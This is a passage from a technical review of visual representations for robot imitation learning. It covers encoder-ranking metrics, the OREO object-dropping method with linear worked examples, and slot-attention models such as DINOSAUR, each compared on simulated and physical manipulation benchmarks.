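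These results do not directly contradict Burns and colleagues. Dong and colleagues present segmentation as the earlier study's metric, but they measured it differently, by training a small network on the frozen features to reproduce the simulator's masks. Such a network can find information about object boundaries that the class token's attention does not show, so an encoder could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Dong and colleagues also included two ResNets and an image generator among their nine encoders, although the earlier correlation was never meant to apply to these. They mostly measured success in ordinary test scenes, without deliberately adding objects or changing the lighting.

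So it is still unclear whether emergent segmentation predicts robustness to clutter in newer encoders. Dong and colleagues do show that segmentation ability is a poor general guide to which encoder will give the best policy, but their study also covers only older encoders, all nine from 2023 or earlier. *Theia Distilling Diverse Vision Foundation Models for Robot Learning* (2024) suggests another predictor, based on how much the lengths of the feature vectors vary within an image, but only as a hypothesis.

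The best encoder also varied between simulators. Encoders trained on ImageNet did well in MetaWorld, the two DINO models in RoboCasa, and R3M in SimplerEnv, despite its weak results under the visual changes that Burns and colleagues tested. An engineer therefore needs a simulator that resembles the real task, or a way to estimate the state of real scenes. When Dong and colleagues estimated states with an object detector, the correlation with policy success was 0.53, compared with 0.71 for exact states from the simulator.

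They also compared scores from the simulated WidowX tasks with the success of a physical arm on two of those tasks. The correlation was about as strong as in simulation, but they tested only five encoders. With five data points, even a correlation of 0.7 has a confidence interval of about −0.5 to 0.98.

Dong and colleagues repeated the calculation using only the state of the target objects and the gripper. The correlation with policy success fell from 0.69 to 0.62 in MetaWorld and rose only from 0.76 to 0.77 in RoboCasa, where the ranking errors were slightly more serious. It should have risen more if good encoders were those that concentrated on what the task requires. Instead, encoders that supported good policies tended to represent the whole scene well, including the parts that did not matter to the task.

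### When the encoder trains with the policy

Most of these results are for frozen encoders, but researchers often fine-tune the encoder on the demonstrations when training a robot policy, which can change the ranking. The table shows success rates in MetaWorld for three of the encoders that Dong and colleagues tested. For the last column, the encoder was also trained to predict the state of the scene as part of fine-tuning.

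| Encoder | Frozen (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Fine-tuned with state prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT trained on ImageNet labels | 65.0 | 68.3 | 74.0 |
| ViT trained to fill in hidden patches | 62.6 | 64.8 | 71.2 |
| CLIP | 56.2 | 76.5 | 80.1 |

Of the three encoders, CLIP was the worst when frozen and the best after fine-tuning. DINOv2 also improved a lot, to 76.7%, while MoCo v3 hardly improved. The state score still correlated well with success, but Dong and colleagues recomputed it after fine-tuning the encoders on the state labels. A score measured on a frozen encoder is a less reliable guide to how well that encoder will do once fine-tuned. Burns and colleagues ran a smaller fine-tuning experiment in the simulated kitchen, with 25 demonstrations. The standard encoders still did better than the ones built for manipulation, but the experiment did not test whether the Jaccard index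 still predicted the encoders' ranking.

Fine-tuning may also undo some of the benefit of a well-chosen encoder, because the action loss can make the encoder itself more sensitive to a misleading cue such as the box beside the cup. Adding state prediction to the loss gives the encoder a reason to keep representing every object accurately:

L = L_policy + λ L_state

where λ sets the weight of the second term. This raised success by 3 to 7 percentage points for all five encoders that Dong and colleagues tried. Removing the second term after an initial phase of training gave smaller gains. But the experiment did not include added distractors, so it does not show that the policies became less dependent on irrelevant objects.

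Either score is best used to shorten a list of candidate encoders. The engineer can then train a policy on each of the best two or three, fine-tuning the encoders if the final system will use fine-tuned ones, and compare the policies on matched scenes with distractors added, removed and swapped.

### Why a separate feature for the box is still a usable cue

Even a perfect encoder would leave the problem of the cardboard box unsolved. Suppose the encoder gives the policy two numbers, the horizontal position of the cup, x_c, and that of the box, x_b, each measured from its average in the demonstrations. The box always stands ten centimetres to the right of the cup, so in the training data these two numbers are always equal. A linear policy reaches for

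â = w_c x_c + w_b x_b

and reproduces every demonstration exactly as long as w_c + w_b = 1. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes them by equal amounts at every step, and both end at 0.5. When someone moves the box to the other side of the cup, x_b is 20 centimetres lower than the training data would imply, and the hand misses the cup by 0.5 × 20 = 10 centimetres.

The encoder does affect the size of the error. If it represents the box's position at twice the scale of the cup's, perhaps because the box is larger and easier to see, the same training gives the box 80% of the influence on the action, and the hand misses by 16 centimetres. An encoder that represented the cup more strongly would reduce the error, but someone would have to know in advance that the cup was the object that mattered.

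Separate features for the cup and the box help once something other than the encoder determines which object the policy should use. If the box moves independently of the cup in the demonstrations, only w_c = 1 and w_b = 0 will fit them, and the policy can learn to ignore the box. If the encoder supplied only the average of the two positions, no weight on that average could remove the influence of the box. Separation also makes it easier to mask the box or give it its own vector, and *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026) compares seven pretrained encoders with object-centric models of this kind. Neither the Jaccard index nor the state score shows which object the robot is supposed to pick up, so the decision to ignore the box has to come from the demonstrations, the training procedure or a person.

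## Dropping whole objects at random during training

Hiding the box beside the cup some of the time during training can weaken a policy's dependence on the box. If nobody has identified the misleading object, every object has to be hidden some of the time, including the cup. Park and colleagues, whose Pong experiment showed a policy using the score, built a method of this kind called object-aware regularization (OREO). It needs only demonstrations, without object labels, a reward or interaction with the environment during training.

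Park and colleagues observe that a cloned policy often focuses on one small region of the image, usually the one showing the most noticeable effect of the expert's action. If that region disappears at random during training, the policy has to learn to act on other evidence.

### Grouping the image into codes

OREO first estimates roughly which parts of an image belong together. It does this with a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a network that compresses an image into a grid of entries from a fixed-length list and then rebuilds the image from the grid. The list, called the codebook, contains K vectors e₁, …, e_K, which the network learns during training. Park and colleagues used K = 512.

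The encoder g turns an image s into a feature map, a grid of cells with a vector hᵢ in each. An arcade frame of 84 × 84 pixels becomes a grid of roughly 10 × 10 cells. Each cell then takes the number of the nearest codebook vector:

q(i) = argminₖ ‖hᵢ − eₖ‖

Let r be the same grid with every hᵢ replaced by its codebook vector. A decoder d rebuilds the image from r alone, and the whole network trains on the loss

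‖s − d(r)‖² + ‖sg[h] − r‖² + β‖sg[r] − h‖²

where sg[·] means that training treats the quantity in brackets as a constant. The first term makes the rebuilt image resemble the original. The second pulls the codebook vectors towards the encoder's outputs. The third, with β = 0.25, keeps the outputs close to their codebook vectors so that cells do not keep switching codes.

This loss doesn't refer to objects, but each code has to summarize what a patch of the image looks like, so patches that look alike tend to get the same code. Park and colleagues plotted the codes for eight games and saw that the two paddles in Pong had the same or similar codes, as did all the carrots in Gopher. They did not measure how closely the codes follow object outlines.

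### Masking every cell that shares a code

The policy has its own encoder f, which starts as a copy of g and continues to train with the policy. For each training image, OREO draws one random variable per code, mₖ, which is 0 with probability p (drop) and 1 otherwise (keep). Every cell takes the value drawn for its code, so the mask is Mᵢ = m_q(i). The policy then trains on the usual cloning loss with masked features:

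L = −log π(a | f(s) ⊙ M / (1 − p))

⊙ multiplies each cell's features by the cell's mask value. Dividing by 1 − p keeps the average size of the features the same as in an unmasked image.

In a small example, a grid of three rows and four columns contains a table (code 3), a cup (code 7) and a box (code 12). The drop probability is 0.5, and the random draw drops only code 12. The accompanying table shows one feature per cell.

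| Row | Codes | Features before | Features after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Middle | 3, 7, 12, 12 | 0.1, 0.8, 1.5, 1.4 | 0.2, 1.6, 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 3, 7, 12, 12 | 0.2, 0.6, 1.3, 1.5 | 0.4, 1.2, 0, 0 |

The box has vanished from the features, but the training loss still asks for the expert's original action.

Older methods also hide information at random, but they ignore object boundaries. Dropout removes individual numbers from the feature map. In the example, it would erase this feature from all four of the box's cells in only one image in 16. Real feature maps have many features per cell, so some information about the box nearly always remains. DropBlock removes square blocks of neighbouring cells, which may cover half of the box and half of the cup. Cutout blanks out a random square of the input image.

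Park and colleagues computed the codes for all images once, before training the policy, and averaged the loss over five masks per image. Training took six hours on one GPU, compared with three for ordinary cloning, because it included training the VQ-VAE. The finished policy uses neither masks nor the VQ-VAE, so it runs as fast as one trained by ordinary cloning.

### What dropping does in a linear example

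The following example is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Suppose that a linear policy computes its action by adding up one contribution from each object, â = Σ cⱼ. OREO multiplies each contribution by mⱼ/(1 − p), which has a mean of 1 and a variance of p/(1 − p). Averaged over all masks, the squared error is therefore

E(a − Σ mⱼcⱼ/(1 − p))² = (a − Σ cⱼ)² + p/(1 − p) × Σ cⱼ²

Dropping objects has the same effect as penalising the square of each object's contribution to the action. The penalty for one contribution of 1 is twice the total penalty for two contributions of 0.5, so it favours spreading the action over several objects.

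The formula also shows why the method has to drop a whole object at once. If an object covers n cells that contribute equally, dropping the cells independently makes the object's penalty n times smaller than dropping them together, so a large box would hardly be penalized.

Let u be the cause and v the nuisance variable, each with a variance of 1. The correct action is a = u, and u = v in every demonstration. The encoder supplies the features u and 3v, so the nuisance is three times as salient as the cause. As in the earlier example of the cup and the box, ordinary training gives each variable influence in proportion to the square of its salience, so the cause contributes 0.1 of the action and the nuisance 0.9.

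With dropping at p = 0.5, the factor p/(1 − p) is 1. If b₁ and b₂ are the shares of the cause and the nuisance, training minimizes

(1 − b₁ − b₂)² + b₁² + b₂²

and the minimum is at b₁ = b₂ = 1/3. The nuisance has lost its advantage in salience, because the penalty depends on what each object contributes and not on the size of its weight. If the nuisance becomes independent of the cause at test time, the expected squared error is (1 − b₁)² + b₂².

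| Policy | Share of cause | Share of nuisance | Error in training scenes | Error with independent nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.62 |
| Dropping, p = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Same action every time | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cause only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping objects at random removes about two-thirds of the test error, but it does not identify the cause. The cause and the nuisance are interchangeable in the demonstrations and the penalty is the same for both, so the policy ends up relying on them equally. No drop probability brings the error below 0.5. *CIVIL* (2025) analyses a related linear case without dropping, in which a cup always stands next to a bowl, and finds the same kind of failure.

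Dropping can even do harm when the correlation is imperfect. Suppose u and v have a correlation of 0.9 instead of 1. Given enough data, ordinary cloning would then rely on the cause alone, because nothing else fits every demonstration, and its test error would be zero. Spencer and colleagues have this case in mind when they argue that sufficiently varied data solves the problem. With dropping at p = 0.5, the shares are 0.37 and 0.28 and the test error is 0.47.

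Unlike the linear policy, a deep network can switch which object it follows depending on which objects are visible. Masked cells contain exact zeros, so the network can usually tell which objects are missing. It could follow the box whenever the box is visible, and follow the cup only when the box is gone. Such a policy would fit the masked images about as well as one that always follows the cup, but it would still miss the cup after someone moves the box. Dropping objects therefore ensures that a policy can act without the box, but only a test can show whether the policy uses the box less when it is visible.

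### Results in arcade games

Park and colleagues tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen. The demonstrations were 20 or 50 games per title, played by a trained reinforcement-learning agent. They trained eight policies per game and method, played 100 episodes with each, and put the results on a common scale:

human-normalized score = (policy's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

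They repeated the experiment on the original games, without the printed action. In the table, RandomShift moves the whole image by a few random pixels.

| Method | Printed action, mean (%) | Printed action, median (%) | Original games, mean (%) | Original games, median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 73.2 | 44.1 | 82.0 | 46.7 |
| Dropout | 79.0 | 47.4 | 91.5 | 53.3 |
| DropBlock | 91.7 | 49.8 | 99.0 | 47.7 |
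| Cutout | 69.5 | 42.0 | 75.0 | 42.9 |
| RandomShift | 88.1 | 47.6 | 91.7 | 47.3 |
| OREO | 105.6 | 51.2 | 114.9 | 53.6 |

With the printed action, OREO scored higher than cloning in 25 of the 27 games, higher than DropBlock in 21, and highest of all the methods in 15. The medians are much closer together than the means, because a few games in which the policies far exceed the human score raise the means. OREO's median is only 1.4 points above DropBlock's, so in a typical game dropping whole objects is only slightly better than dropping blocks.

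The two exceptions are Asterix, where OREO scored 180.8 and cloning 292.2, and Breakout, where they scored 4.2 and 5.7. The cloning score in Asterix varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 168) that the difference may be noise. In Breakout, every method played badly. A VQ-VAE can rebuild most of the Breakout screen without the tiny ball, which might explain why OREO did not help, although OREO did well in Pong, where the ball is also tiny. In the results for the original games, OREO averaged exactly zero in DemonAttack, against 238.8 for cloning, and the paper does not explain why.

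The table leaves some doubt about why OREO works. If OREO helped mainly by ignoring the printed action, it should lose less than cloning when the number appears. Instead, its mean score fell by 9.3 points and cloning's fell by 8.8, so its lead shrank slightly, from 32.9 points to 32.4. Park and colleagues take the gains in the original games as evidence that causal confusion also occurs naturally there, as with the score in Pong. That is plausible, but ordinary regularization, which helps networks trained on few demonstrations for many reasons, would produce the same pattern.

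The clearest evidence that OREO reduces causal confusion comes from Pong. In the original game, cloning won by 3.7 points and OREO by 12.5. OREO closed roughly 70% of the gap between cloning and the earlier policy trained with the score masked out, although this comparison is between separate experiments. Unlike masking, OREO did not require anyone to identify the score as the problem.

### Comparisons with methods that look for the cause

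The method of de Haan and colleagues tries to identify which variables are causes. It trains a policy that works with any subset of variables hidden, then finds the best subset by running the policy in the environment or asking an expert. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* notes that methods which completely mask nuisance variables generally need either access to the expert's reward or an expert who can answer questions. OREO needs neither, but its finished policy never masks nuisance variables.

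Park and colleagues reimplemented the method of de Haan and colleagues for images. Without interaction, it had a mean score of 71.7%, slightly below behavioral cloning. With 100 episodes of interaction in six games, it improved but remained behind OREO in most of them. Park and colleagues suspect that the first step limits the method, because separating an image into independent variables is still difficult. In most of the six games, OREO also beat two methods that each learned from 20 million steps of practice in the environment.

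Another approach is to remove information the policy does not need. Park and colleagues tested DropBottleneck, which learns to drop features that are redundant for predicting a target, here the expert's action. It scored 8.2 in Pong, compared with 14.2 for OREO, but did slightly better than OREO in CrazyClimber. They argue that this approach cannot solve causal confusion in general, because the nuisance variable helps predict the action in the demonstrations, so a method that keeps predictive features will keep it too.

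### Driving, and the effect of the settings

The paper also reports success rates from a test in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 150 demonstrations, 25 routes per task and four training runs.

| Task | Cloning (%) | Dropout (%) | DropBlock (%) | OREO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 75.0 | 82.0 | 74.0 | 87.0 |
| One turn | 43.0 | 59.0 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
| Navigation | 16.9 | 30.4 | 21.7 | 35.7 |
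| Navigation with moving obstacles | 18.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 | 30.0 |

OREO performed best on every task, but on all except the one-turn task, its lead over Dropout was smaller than the spread between runs. These results therefore support dropping of some kind more strongly than they support dropping whole objects instead of single features. Dropout and DropBlock also ranked in the opposite order from the games. The experiment added no misleading cue, so it measures general driving ability.

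Park and colleagues varied three settings on eight of the games:

- Performance rose as the drop probability went from 0.25 to 0.5 to 0.75. The main results use 0.5, so they may understate what the method can do.
- Of codebooks with 64, 128 and 512 entries, the intermediate size did best.
- OREO improved on cloning with anything from 5 to 50 demonstrations. It beat Dropout and DropBlock at every size except 5, probably because a VQ-VAE is hard to train on so few images.

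Accuracy on held-out demonstrations is no guide here either, so tuning these settings costs rollouts.

Another experiment tested whether the VQ-VAE alone explains the gain. With the VQ-VAE's encoder held fixed, the mean score on the eight games was 41.3% for cloning and 53.0% for cloning with DropBlock. Ordinary cloning scored 70.8% and OREO 100.1%. A fixed encoder trained only to reconstruct images lacks details that the policy needs. However, OREO fine-tunes that encoder, and none of the reported comparisons fine-tunes it without masks. Some of the gain may therefore come from starting with a pretrained encoder.

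OREO also works with several frames at once, as many robot policies require. Given four consecutive frames, it dropped the same codes from all of them. Its mean score on the eight games was 87.4%, compared with 62.3% for cloning and 71.0% for Dropout.

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) later used OREO as a baseline in *GABRIL*, on 15 Atari games with human demonstrations. They too found that no method performed best in every game, and report that OREO improved when they added supervision from the player's gaze. They left OREO out of their driving comparison because it trained too slowly, which may matter when training on large sets of robot video.

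### Evidence from robot arms

Park and colleagues did not test any manipulation tasks and mention robotic manipulation only as a possible application. The closest later test is in *VIOLA* (Zhu, Joshi and colleagues, 2022), which used OREO as a baseline on three tasks with a simulated Franka arm. Each policy learnt from 100 demonstrations and ran from 100 starting positions, with three training runs. BC-RNN is a cloned policy with a memory of past images.

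| Task | Scene | Cloning (%) | OREO (%) | BC-RNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting boxes | Original | 25.1 | 38.7 | 62.8 |
| Sorting boxes | Added distractors | 14.5 | 26.0 | 46.7 |
| Stacking boxes | Original | 14.9 | 13.3 | 27.8 |
| Stacking boxes | Added distractors | 5.6 | 5.6 | 14.4 |
| Kitchen sequence | Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen sequence | Added distractors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OREO helped with sorting and made no real difference to the other two tasks. With distractors, its sorting result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points. A memory of past images helped much more than OREO.

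Even this comparison may not test object dropping. Zhu and colleagues describe OREO as a method that learns discrete codes and then trains a policy on them, and *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes the same comparison similarly, but neither description mentions dropping. If the baseline left out dropping, it would resemble the fixed VQ-VAE that did worse than ordinary cloning in the arcade games. The distractors were also new at test time, so the experiment measured robustness to unfamiliar clutter. There seems to be no published test of OREO on a robot arm whose demonstrations contain a misleading object.

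Zhu and colleagues report on a simpler kind of random hiding. Their policy receives features from image regions that probably contain objects, and in half of the training images they filled a random patch, 2% to 5% of the image, with noise. This raised success in the sorting task from 62.0% to 74.4% with distractors and from 38.6% to 68.3% with objects in new places. They think the noise kept the policy from memorizing where the regions were in the demonstrations. The same method made BC-RNN worse, and Cutout, a similar method, lowered the mean score in the arcade games. Hiding random patches may therefore help mainly when the policy already receives its input object by object.

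Other work on robot arms drops a whole input suspected of being a shortcut. *SLA* (2026) dropped the robot's joint and gripper readings while training a VLA on 50 simulated tasks, because a policy can memorize which motion follows from which arm position. The table shows success rates after training on clean scenes.

| Share of training samples without robot state | Clean test scenes (%) | Randomized test scenes (%) |
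|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.5 | 20.7 |
| 25% | 86.0 | 72.3 |
| 50% | 66.5 | 41.3 |
| 75% | 72.1 | 51.6 |
| 100% | 62.4 | 50.9 |

Dropping the input a quarter of the time worked far better than never dropping it, and also better than removing it altogether. The results in between were uneven, which suggests a good deal of noise. But the experiment shows that randomly dropping a whole source of information can help a robot arm a lot, at least when a person chooses the source.

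The nearest result for objects is the red cube experiment, in which Chen and colleagues restored success on the bare table by varying the number of extra cubes between demonstrations. Leaving real objects off the table has the same purpose as masking them in the features. It doesn't depend on a VQ-VAE to find the objects, but it requires new demonstrations or a simulator.

### When the dropped object is the target

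With p = 0.5, OREO hides the cup in half of the masks. In half of those, the box is still visible and the target action is still to reach for the cup. The box is then the best evidence available, so a quarter of the masks directly train the policy to follow the box.

In another quarter, both objects are hidden. A policy trained with squared error then does best by predicting roughly the average demonstrated action, unless other inputs reveal where the cup was. On a robot, the arm's position often reveals this, because an arm halfway through a reach is already heading for the target. Hiding the target may therefore strengthen the shortcut that *SLA* tried to weaken.

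In the linear example, hiding the target also makes the actions too small. The two shares add up to 2/3, so if the cup stands 15 cm from its average position, the hand moves only 10 cm and misses by 5 cm, even though nothing in the scene has changed. A game-playing policy can tolerate this error because it only has to give the right button the highest probability. This may be why a high drop probability worked well in the games, and it is a reason not to copy that setting for an arm. A deep network can avoid much of the error if it can detect which objects are missing.

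One remedy is to phase out the dropping before training ends, so that the policy sees only complete images in the final steps. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026), which prepares a two-armed robot for camera failures, does this when dropping whole inputs. Its drop probability rises to 0.6 and then falls to zero over the last fifth of the 300,000 training steps. With object dropping, this could restore the size of the actions, but the policy could also start relying on the box again.

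The other remedy is to never drop the target. In the linear example, the penalty then applies only to the nuisance, and training minimizes (1 − b₁ − b₂)² + b₂². The minimum is at b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0 for any drop probability above zero, and the test error falls from 0.56 to zero. But someone has to specify which object is the target. If they protect the box by mistake, the policy relies completely on the box and the error is 2, which is worse than with no dropping.

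### When a code is not an object

The codes in a VQ-VAE describe appearance, so they match objects only roughly. Two red cups on a table will probably have the same code, in which case OREO always hides them together. The policy then never trains on an image with the target but not its lookalike, and the method does not push it to rely on one cup rather than the other. If the cause and the nuisance have the same code in the linear example, the penalty applies to their sum. The cause gets a share of 0.05 and the nuisance 0.45, the same ratio as without dropping, and the test error is 1.1.

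The opposite problem occurs when one object has several codes. A cardboard box with a printed label and a shaded side might have three. At p = 0.5, OREO hides the whole box in one mask out of eight, and in the others some part of the box still shows where it is. The penalty on the box is a third as large, which raises its share to 0.6 and lowers the cup's to 0.2, and the test error is 1.0. Similarity between the codes does not help, because the method draws a separate random variable for each one.

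A small codebook merges objects and a large one splits them, which fits the finding that an intermediate size worked best. Arcade games are an easy case because their figures are flat and look the same wherever they appear. Images from a camera above a real table show shadows, reflections and objects from changing angles, so a cup's code may change as the cup moves.

Information can also get around the mask. OREO masks the feature map after the encoder has processed the complete image, and each cell of the map depends on a large area of that image. With the layer sizes that Park and colleagues list, this area is about 70 × 70 pixels out of 84 × 84, although the pixels near its centre usually matter most. A cell over bare table can therefore carry some information about the box next to it. The encoder trains along with the policy, so the loss also rewards it for copying useful information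 into cells that are likely to survive the mask. Hiding the object in the camera image would prevent this, but that requires a segmentation mask for each object instead of a grid of codes.

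## Giving the policy a set of object vectors instead of an image

An object-centric representation describes the scene as a set of vectors, ideally one for each object, whereas OREO's codes match objects only roughly. A policy using object vectors might receive one for the cup, one for the box and one for the table. If someone puts a kettle on the table, the ideal representation gains a fourth vector and the other three stay the same.

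Some standard encoders summarize the whole image in a single vector, which mixes a target object, such as a cup, with everything else in view. Others output one vector per patch, 196 for a typical ViT, and the policy has to learn which patches belong to the same object. To get object vectors, researchers either train a network to group the patches without labels, usually with slot attention, or run a pretrained segmentation model and encode each mask as a vector.

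### How slot attention divides an image

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced a module that turns N patch features into K vectors called slots, where the engineer chooses K. Each slot starts as a random draw from the same Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread the network learns during training.

Linear layers then turn each slot j into a query qⱼ and each patch i into a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The key determines which slots the patch matches, and the value is the information it passes on. The match between patch i and slot j is

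Mᵢⱼ = kᵢ · qⱼ / √D

where D is the length of the vectors. A softmax across the slots turns these logits into shares:

aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ)

With the softmax across slots, the slots compete for each patch, because their shares of it add up to 1 and a larger share for one leaves less for the others. Ordinary attention instead takes the softmax across patches, separately for each query, so several slots could all describe the cup and none the box.

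The next step rescales the shares so that they add up to 1 over the patches of each slot, and averages the values with these weights:

wᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / Σₙ aₙⱼ, uⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼvᵢ

Without the rescaling, a slot that covers a hundred patches of table would receive a far larger update than one that covers four patches of cup. A gated recurrent unit, a small network for updating a memory, combines uⱼ with the old slot. The new slots produce new queries, and the procedure repeats. The original paper uses three iterations.

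All slots share the same parameters and the same starting distribution, so any slot can describe any object, and an engineer can change the number of slots after training. But the cup may not always be in the third slot, so the policy has to identify it from the contents of the vectors.

This can go wrong, for example, in an image with three patches where two slots already represent a cup and a table. The third patch shows a kettle that matches neither slot well, with logits of 1.0 and 0.5.

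| Patch | Logit, cup slot | Logit, table slot | Share, cup slot | Share, table slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Table | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Kettle | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The shares in the cup slot add up to 1.62, so the kettle supplies 0.62/1.62, or 38%, of that slot's update. Suppose one of the values is the horizontal position, which is 10 cm for the cup, 25 cm for the table patch and 40 cm for the kettle. Without the kettle, the cup slot gives a position of 10.3 cm. With it, the slot gives 21.7 cm, although the cup has not moved.

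In a real network, the later rounds may change this split, but the softmax cannot discard a patch. With only two slots, it has to assign the kettle to the cup's slot, the table's slot or partly to both.

### Why DINOSAUR reconstructs features instead of pixels

These steps don't refer to objects, so the module has to learn the grouping in training. Locatello and colleagues trained it by reconstruction. A decoder turns each slot into a picture and a map of where that picture applies, and the sum of the pictures, weighted by these maps, has to match the original image. The slots cannot hold every detail, so the reconstruction is more accurate when each slot covers a region that is easy to summarize.

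This worked very well on computer-generated scenes of plain geometric shapes, where the grouping scored 98.8 on the adjusted Rand index. The index measures how well the predicted and true groupings agree on which pairs of pixels belong together, with 100 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. On ordinary photographs, however, the same approach divides the image into patterns that don't correspond to the objects.

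*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) attributes the failure to the pixels. A network can reduce the pixel error quickly by getting the colours right, and colour identifies an object only when each object has its own. The paper's method, DINOSAUR, keeps slot attention but reconstructs the patch features of a frozen DINO encoder:

L = ‖h − Σⱼ mⱼ ⊙ ŷⱼ‖²

Here h contains the DINO features, ŷⱼ is the decoder's reconstruction from slot j, and the masks mⱼ add up to 1 at every patch. DINO features vary much less within an object than pixels do. The handle and the shaded side of a cup look different but have similar features, so one slot can reconstruct both easily.

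Two experiments support this explanation. When the slots received DINO features as input but had to reconstruct pixels, they produced stripes. An encoder trained from scratch to reconstruct DINO features found objects about as well as a pretrained one. The reconstruction target therefore mattered more than the input.

The choice of pretrained features mattered less. On COCO, whose photographs often contain dozens of objects, the index was 40.9 with DINO targets and 40.4 with MoCo v3 targets. It was still 37.7 with features from an encoder trained to fill in hidden patches, the kind Burns and colleagues had used as their example of attention that does not segment.

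A score near 40 also means the grouping is far from perfect. DINOSAUR sometimes puts several related objects into one slot or splits one object between slots. A transformer decoder tends to put objects of the same kind into one slot, which would be a serious problem with two cups on the table. A simpler decoder that processes each slot separately is better at telling them apart. Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues (2025) used the simpler kind for their robot version of DINOSAUR in *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation*.

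### Carrying slots through a video

If every frame started from new random slots, the cup might be in slot 3 in one frame and slot 7 in the next. Video methods avoid this by starting each frame from the previous frame's slots. The slot that described the cup then starts with a query similar to the cup's features, so it usually matches the cup again after the cup has moved a few pixels.

Video also provides evidence about what belongs together, because the parts of an object move together. Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2023), in *Object-Centric Learning for Real-World Videos by Predicting Temporal Feature Similarities*, use this in VideoSAUR, an extension of DINOSAUR. For each patch, the decoder has to predict where similar patches will be k frames later. The target is a probability distribution over the patches of the later frame:

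Pᵢₙ = exp(Aᵢₙ/τ) / Σₗ exp(Aᵢₗ/τ)

where Aᵢₙ is the cosine similarity between patch i now and patch n later, τ controls how concentrated the distribution is, and patches with negative similarity are left out. One slot can predict the motion of many patches cheaply if they all move in the same way. Objects that stand still also contribute, because the network has to predict which patches resemble each other. On a varied set of YouTube videos, VideoSAUR reached an index of 39.5. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 20.0, less than the 24 that comes from simply cutting the image into blocks.

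### Slots against standard encoders on robot tasks

The largest test of slots under visual changes is *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, by Chapin, Machado and colleagues. They compared two versions of DINOSAUR with five standard encoders, all frozen. The same transformer policy received each encoder's vectors along with the robot's state and the instruction. DINOSAUR produced ten slots per image.

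Both versions use DINOv2 features and a transformer layer that passes slots from one frame to the next. DINOSAUR* learnt to form slots from COCO photographs, while DINOSAUR-Rob* learnt from video in three robot datasets.

The simulated tests used MetaWorld, with three random seeds and 50 rollouts per task. The physical tests used a Franka arm on four tasks, such as putting cans in a bin, with 50 demonstrations per task and 12 rollouts per task and condition. The table shows success rates in scenes that differ from the demonstrations.

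| Encoder | Simulated, distractors (%) | Simulated, textures (%) | Simulated, lighting (%) | Physical, distractors (%) | Physical, textures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VC-1 | 6 | 0 | 23 | 3 | 2 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 0 | 22 | 15 | 10 |
| DINOv2 | 39 | 27 | 52 | 6 | 8 |
| Theia | 65 | 28 | 48 | 6 | 8 |
| DINOSAUR* | 21 | 48 | 71 | 27 | 29 |
| DINOSAUR-Rob* | 46 | 36 | 65 | 37 | 44 |

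The slot models clearly perform best under new textures and lighting. With distractors in simulation, the best encoder is Theia, which combines what several other vision models have learnt. Chapin and colleagues suggest that Theia benefits from including CLIP, whose training on captioned images may help the policy ignore irrelevant patches. Theia scored 19 points higher than DINOSAUR-Rob*, but the two models' results varied between seeds by 10 and 14 points, so their ranking is uncertain.

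Comparing DINOv2 with DINOSAUR* shows the effect of slots most directly, because DINOSAUR* adds a slot layer to the same frozen DINOv2 encoder. In simulation, the slots raised success by 21 points with new textures and 19 with new lighting, but lowered it by 18 with added distractor objects, even though slots are designed to separate objects.

Slots also helped with distractors on the physical arm. In familiar scenes, DINOSAUR-Rob* succeeded 56% of the time, about as often as ResNet-50, the best standard encoder. In cluttered scenes, if the rates come from 48 rollouts, DINOSAUR-Rob* succeeded about 18 times and ResNet-50 about 7 times. Newcombe's method gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 39 percentage points for the difference, so the lead is probably real for these policies, but its size is very uncertain. DINOSAUR-Rob* still failed in almost two-thirds of its attempts in cluttered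 scenes.

Some of that lead comes from the robot video, which the standard encoders did not have. Without it, DINOSAUR* had a 27% success rate, and its lead over ResNet-50 could be due to chance. Robot video did not always help. In familiar physical scenes, DINOSAUR's success rate was 48% after training on COCO but 26% after training on DROID, the least uniform of the three robot datasets. Training on all three robot datasets raised it to 56%. Repeating this training takes relatively little computing power, since Chapin and colleagues' earlier models trained for about 80 hours on one GPU.

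### When two objects share a slot

Chapin and colleagues looked at which patches each slot covered as they added objects to the MetaWorld scenes. The slots for the background and the arm hardly changed, but distractors' features leaked into the slots that contained the target or the gripper, as the kettle's do in the earlier example. They call this slot merging. In one failure from the 2025 study, the slot that should have described a hammer also covered a brown box.

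When one slot merges two objects, such as a hammer and a box, a new object can change the description of an old one, which the separate vectors were supposed to prevent. The policy has no access to the image, so it cannot use it to tell the two objects apart.

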